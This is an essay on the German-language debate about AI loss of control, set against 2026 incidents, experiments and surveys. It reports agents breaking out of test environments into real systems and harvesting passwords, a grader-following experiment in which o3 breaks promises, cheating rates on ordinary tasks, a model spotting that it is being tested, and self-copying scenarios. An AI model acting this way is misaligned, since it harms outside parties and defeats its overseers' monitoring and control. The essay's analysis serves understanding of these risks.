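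Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, argued that the risk comes from what people do with models, and that greater capability alone doesn't make them riskier. A few years ago, she said, nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of tools, or set it security puzzles that it could solve more easily by leaving the test environment. Geiping disagreed about capability, saying that models from half a year earlier could have had the same tools and puzzles and still failed, because they couldn't keep at a task for long enough. The new ones could search for weaknesses for days or weeks.

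Both must be right to some extent, because a model needs both capability and tools to break into anything. But Lauscher also said that people give models more tools and harder goals because the models have improved. If so, greater capability leads to risky uses, and the choice she emphasises becomes harder to make each year.

When the moderator asked how likely a real loss of control was, Geiping described a model with access to the internet and its own server copying itself to rented computers elsewhere, so that its developers lose track of it. He stressed that this was still hypothetical and that nobody had yet lost a model, but he regarded it as a question for the coming year. He said the models in the recent cases had broken out to solve their test tasks, because that was what they were motivated to do.

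Kersting interrupted him at the word "motivated" to say that models have no motivation. Motivation would imply self-interest and, in a sense, self-awareness, which he said models do not yet have. He added that Anthropic had lowered its safeguards and explicitly told the models to try to get out.

Geiping was happy to give up the word, and considered what to call the process a semantic question of little importance. He thought the models' instrumental goals were enough to explain what they did. In the Anthropic case, he said, the task was to exploit one particular weakness under clear rules, and using the internet was a means to that end. This also contradicts Kersting's account, because a model that escapes to finish another task is not following an order to escape.

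Kersting later said that if a car in a crash test drove through the wall and hit a spectator, people would ask what was wrong with the safety precautions, rather than marvel at how capable the car was. This is a fair criticism of the companies, and Geiping also thought OpenAI should have paid for a more secure test environment. But he added that six months earlier nobody had considered it possible for a model to break through such a barrier. If a wall had stopped every previous car, engineers would want to find out what had changed about the car as well as replace the wall.

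Kersting also worried that Europe was losing the ability to use the best models for its own research because Germans talked about little except risk. The moderator brought up the recent shutdown of two Anthropic models that people in Europe had relied on. The shutdown is a good reason for Europe to build up its own expertise, which Kersting strongly favours, but it isn't evidence either way of how dangerous the models are.

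Geiping didn't sound alarmed either. He said that none of that summer's cases had caused damage and that better monitoring could deal with such problems, as aviation safety work does without passengers noticing. He said OpenAI might have millions of agents running internally at any moment and had not been watching the ones that broke out. He was less reassuring about training. Developers show a model many examples of good behaviour and hope that it generalises, but they cannot write a rule into it that always holds, or easily separate the ability to solve problems from the ability to solve them in ways nobody wants. Kersting objected that his own field, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, can impose some rules, though he didn't claim this always works.

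Nobody at the briefing discussed extinction. Kersting argued against describing machines in human terms and against panic, and it would be easy to misquote him as saying that nothing can go wrong.

### Does a dangerous machine need a will?

Many people find the argument about motivation the most convincing. Hochreiter makes it in Austria when he says that AI has no will of its own, and Kersting joked that these systems won't decide tomorrow to look for another employer. The argument does remove the fear that AI will start hating us, since a language model has no childhood grudges or hunger for status that would give us reason to expect it.

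Kersting's claim that motivation requires self-awareness, even if true, would not do much to answer the usual argument for loss of control. A chess program doesn't want to win, but we can still predict its moves by asking what would help it win. The argument requires only that a system with enough ability and access be predictable in this way.

Lauscher separated autonomy from will and consciousness. An autonomous system, in her sense, has tools and a task, and can work out for itself which steps to take and whether to call in other agents. She offered the distinction as a correction to sloppy reporting, and it is a good one. But autonomy is what worries people who take existential risk seriously, and she expects it to keep rising steeply because companies see so much money in it.

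Sceptics could make the point about will better by arguing that a goal that serves a task should lapse when the task is finished. A model that goes online to pass a test has no further use for the internet once it has passed, whereas a person who loves power never has enough. Machines without lasting desires might therefore seize resources briefly and locally, but never gain enough power to threaten everyone. This difference from human ambition would be strongly reassuring if all tasks were short. But companies are lengthening tasks from hours to weeks, and some of the most valuable ones, such as running a business or defending a network, have no natural end.

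Kersting gave the sceptics a stronger argument in 2026, when he said that a model may know how to make a biological weapon but has no arms or legs to make it with. This doesn't protect us completely, because an agent with internet access can pay people to do things, but lacking a body does make causing extinction much harder than breaking into a computer. An AI that needs people to run its power stations and chip factories would also destroy itself by killing them. That should hold until robots can do the work, which is when Schmidhuber thinks things become interesting.

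### Who gains from the warnings

Kersting also told the journalists to think about money, because much of the investment in AI has yet to pay off and companies nearing a stock-market listing want to earn something. He was careful not to claim that money was behind every warning. Heesen was blunter in 2023, saying that OpenAI imagines a malicious superintelligence and conveniently supplies the tools for dealing with it, which she called a great marketing gimmick.

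The suspicion is a good reason not to take a company's word for how powerful its product is, but it explains less well who is worried. Hoos isn't selling superintelligence, and Coxon gave up his job. At the same briefing, Hoos called for a ban on AGI research and dismissed Q*, a much-discussed secret OpenAI algorithm, as marketing hot air. People who dismiss the risk can also have a financial interest in AI. Kersting, for example, disclosed in 2023 that he had invested in the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

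The useful response is to get evidence from people who have nothing to gain, and the 2026 panel agreed on this. Lauscher found the companies' accounts of the break-ins realistic and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but noted that the companies benefit from the publicity and asked for more independent tests. Kersting wanted Germany to found an AI safety institute like the British one.

### September 2026

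After Coxon's resignation, German-language media covered both sides at length. On 12 September, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Düstere Warnungen* (2026) ("Gloomy warnings") led with an expert who feared that people could get in the way of an AI's goals. Six days later, the same newspaper's *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026) ("The end of the world through AI") asked whether it was all scaremongering, and contrasted those who warn of a total loss of control with those who call such images science fiction. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) ("Researchers warn of super-AI") reported that more and more developers were issuing such warnings and that other experts thought them exaggerated. In a Cologne newspaper, Schmitz's *Büroklammern könnten ausreichen* (2026) ("Paper clips could be enough") presented a researcher's list of five routes to extinction, and Huber's *Wie KI die Menschheit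 auslöschen könnte* (2026) ("How AI could wipe out humanity"), on a Swiss news site, gave six.

The plainest dismissal came in a headline, *Experten halten KI-Auslöschungsszenario für unrealistisch* (2026) ("Experts consider AI extinction scenario unrealistic"). The report's first sentence is more careful, saying that several experts do not consider an out-of-control AI that endangers humanity a realistic *current* scenario. The headline omits "current", but the two sides might have agreed on the narrower claim, since even Hubinger, one of the most alarmed people at Anthropic, calls the risk from present models low.

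*AI going rogue?* (2026), a notice from the Human-IST institute at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, summarises a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found a fragmented debate full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. This is a serious criticism, and anyone who quotes a precise probability of doom should read it. But weak arguments for a danger don't show that the risk is small. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, while AI companies and safety groups publish many of their experiments themselves.

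### The German-speaking case for concern

German speakers as well as Americans were already concerned about superintelligence in 2015, the year of Wahlster's interview. That year the philosopher Thomas Metzinger co-wrote a discussion paper on the opportunities and risks of AI with Adriano Mannino and others, for a Swiss foundation devoted to effective altruism. They thought superintelligence within the century was plausible enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify starting safety research early. They also worried that machines might suffer. Their argument was about what to do under uncertainty, so Wahlster's description of the technology that year could be entirely correct without refuting it.

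Karl von Wendt, a German writer who publishes novels as Karl Olsberg, has argued on LessWrong since 2022 that an AI can become uncontrollable without being AGI. It only has to be better than people at the skills needed to escape their control, such as hacking, planning and persuasion, and may be hopeless at everything else. This is the most direct answer to Kersting's pizza example, because a machine that can't bake may still be able to persuade someone not to switch it off. Von Wendt's argument is stronger on loss of control than on extinction, since an AI with such uneven abilities would probably still need people for a while.

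Von Wendt wants us to build specialised AI for medicine, science and industry, and to leave general superintelligence alone. This is close to what the calmer professors want. Hoos also prefers specialised tools, and Kersting told the journalists in 2026 that a model running a factory machine may not need any knowledge of biology. Kersting recommends such models because they are useful and Europe can afford them, while von Wendt favours them because they are less likely to escape human control.

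Press statements like these are good evidence of what particular people think and why, but poor evidence of what German AI researchers think as a group, because journalists and press offices choose whom to ask. Eight people filled the ten expert places at the three Science Media Center briefings, with Kersting and Hoos each appearing twice. The statements also depend on what people are asked. Nobody asked the August 2025 panel about extinction, so its silence on the subject doesn't show that its members were unconcerned. One of the three had called for a ban on AGI research less than two years before.

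## How the arguments compare with tests and surveys

People can observe what language models do when a task goes badly, even though Kersting and Geiping didn't settle whether the models have motives. In 2026, people had more of this behavior to observe than planned.

### The break-outs of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during cybersecurity tests. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic has described four incidents, the earliest in January, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

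Kersting had told journalists that Anthropic lowered its safeguards and explicitly told the models to try to get out. He was right about the safeguards, and OpenAI's models were also "operating under reduced safeguards". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company switched off its cyber safeguards on purpose, which is normal when measuring what a model can do. But nobody told the models to get out. They were told in the prompts that they had no internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration. Geiping said the Anthropic task came with clear rules, but none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

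Lowered safeguards help explain why nothing stopped the agents. OpenAI mainly blames cheating for their attack on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer but had read online that the test also checked how they got it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and the extra effort didn't raise the agents' scores.

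This weakens the hope that a machine drops its goals once it has finished its task. The agents had what they needed but carried on because they had misjudged what counted as finished. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is the closest match in the companies' accounts to what the loss-of-control argument predicts, because the agents pursued an instrumental goal apart from the task it was supposed to serve. But some agents refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own incidents and no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task".

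Kersting's warning against describing models in human terms finds some support here. In July Anthropic said, based on what its models had written in their reasoning, that they had attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, after its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident and added clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. That makes the corrected account more worrying than the original. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said they were.

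Such behaviour also occurs when testers don't provoke it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute didn't specifically prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as minimums because the program that looks for cheating may miss some.

### A goal without a mind

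Incidents are messy evidence because nobody designed them to answer a question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research ran together.

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader usually decides which attempts earn a reward. Training could therefore produce a model that does what its users want, or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave the same as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

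The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

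The researchers included a second party because of an earlier failure. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users. Opposite preferences rule this out. If *f* is some behaviour, *G* the grader and *D* the developer, the researchers measured

*R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants the opposite) − *R*(*G* wants the opposite, *D* wants *f*)

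where *R* is how often the model does *f*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each one had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Describing the grader as rewarding finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise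 by about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one.

The average of 14 programming tests showed a similar trend, though its strength varied between tests. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership. Training a separate open-weight OpenAI model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

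As with a chess program, none of this requires the model to be conscious. The behaviour is goal-directed because it changes to follow the target, as it did when Højmark and colleagues changed the target. Training can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it, because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task. Hochreiter's remark that an AI does only what someone has taught it is true in the sense that people chose the training, but they didn't choose to teach this behaviour.

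The experiment has limits that matter for the dispute. OpenAI supplied versions of o3 without safety training, so the results don't show how often the models people use behave this way. The researchers tested mainly programming tasks, and their method can't show whether a model pursues high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

Breaking a promise in a test is also very far from killing everyone, which would require a system to keep pursuing a much larger aim, defeat people who were trying to stop it, and manage without the workers who keep its power stations running. Neither the experiment nor the incidents tested anything like that. The July incident wasn't a loss of control in the strict sense, since OpenAI could still stop the agents and began doing so on 19 July. The company also found that if it had applied its current monitoring to those tests, the monitoring would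 have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

The experiment weakens one reassuring argument, because a model that follows its grader may look perfectly obedient, and continuing to reward good behaviour won't distinguish it from one that really is obedient. Højmark and colleagues worry most about what such a model would do when nobody is grading it, or when the grader can't tell good work from bad. They argue that it might generalise badly, but they haven't shown how badly, or that more capable models would seek power.

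### What the market rewards

Schmidhuber expects the pressure to sell products to lead companies to make AI that is good for people. One modest test is whether the AI products now on sale do their work honestly.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

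| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from press reports of the results, including the French article *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* ("Google Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in everyday tasks").

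Schmidhuber could reasonably point to the top of the table, where some commercial agents hardly ever cheat in this test. Google's Gemini 4 models do much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI also seems to have improved quickly. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that the evaluator METR had tested with its standard setup. OpenAI's change in rank is striking, although the numbers from the two tests aren't comparable.

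However, Gemini 3.8 Flash also reached the market. Two models from one company, under much the same commercial pressure, cheated in 8.0 and 62.8 percent of runs. So this pressure still allows a lot of bad behaviour, at least for a while. The figures also can't separate the effect of the pressure from the effects of regulation, embarrassment or a company's own safety staff.

One of Faisal's examples suggests why customers may not fix the problem by themselves. An agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This gave the customer the space but harmed the other team. Market pressure works well against failures that buyers notice, but much less well against harm to people outside the sale, and extinction would be an extreme case of such harm.

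The July incident points to another gap: customers have no influence over a model that they can't buy and may not know exists. OpenAI had built the model mainly responsible for internal research and never planned to release it. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that companies can make their products safer, but OpenAI hadn't given the internal model the same protection.

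A low cheating rate may also be partly misleading. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 noticed that they had put the grader and the user in conflict, treated this as a test, and sided with the user.

### How far off AGI is

Recursive self-improvement would bring AGI sooner, so it matters how much AI research today's agents can do. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in many tests over the past year agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, and these results have led people to speculate that recursive self-improvement is close.

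But these tests cover only narrow tasks, and AI research involves much more. The same article concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do the open-ended part of this research, though it calls this early evidence.

Research may speed up anyway, because a laboratory can move much faster when AI writes its code and runs its experiments, even if people still supply the best ideas. Whether this becomes full recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the work needs those ideas. An early speed-up could be the start of a runaway process or a one-off gain from better tools. We would need several more years to tell which, though probably fewer if it is a runaway process.

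The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, whose panel included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

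Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Given that assumption, the experts' median forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from different people's answers. The date by which the experts gave AGI an even chance is therefore some way after 2050.

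In 2026, a good deal of expert opinion still supports the professors who say AGI is decades away. But a one-in-five chance within thirteen years is hard to reconcile with treating the subject as science fiction, and Kersting's expectation that he wouldn't live to see AGI looks much bolder than it did in 2023.

The panel may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. It also forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the best model completes 80 percent of the time. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. This suggests that the forecast for software tasks in 2026 was too low, but it doesn't prove that the panel is wrong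 about office jobs in 2050.

Some dangers also depend less on when AGI arrives than one might conclude from the debate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fell far short of the panel's definition of AGI.

### How many researchers agree

The best-known survey is now mostly of historical interest. In the autumn of 2023, more than two years before the first break-out, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. About 15 percent of those contacted responded, 2,778 in all. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

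Respondents to one question gave a median probability of 5 percent that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents answered a version that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10 percent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome. Although different people answered the two versions, the discrepancy suggests that many of them had no settled number in mind.

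Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. Many researchers in 2023 therefore agreed with critics who call the danger very unlikely, but a large share disagreed with those who called it fantasy. We don't know how the 85 percent who didn't respond would have answered. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the 5 percent figure is not an estimate of extinction alone.

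In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look more closely at their reasons. Their views fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A similar division separates Hochreiter from the people he disagrees with. Even so, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different tasks tend to call for the same intermediate goals, and the least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the idea wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Kersting heard the argument from Geiping in person and wasn't persuaded.

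The Forecasting Research Institute panel is more recent, but the published highlights of its spring survey do not include an estimate of extinction risk. They show that 57.5 percent of the experts expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42 percent of the public. Someone can expect a positive overall effect and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent.

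None of these surveys gives a separate figure on extinction for researchers in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, or for Europe as a whole, so they cannot show whether the professors whom journalists call are typical of their colleagues. To find out, a survey would need separate questions about extinction and loss of control, because Schmidhuber would presumably put the probability of extinction close to zero but consider loss of control almost certain.
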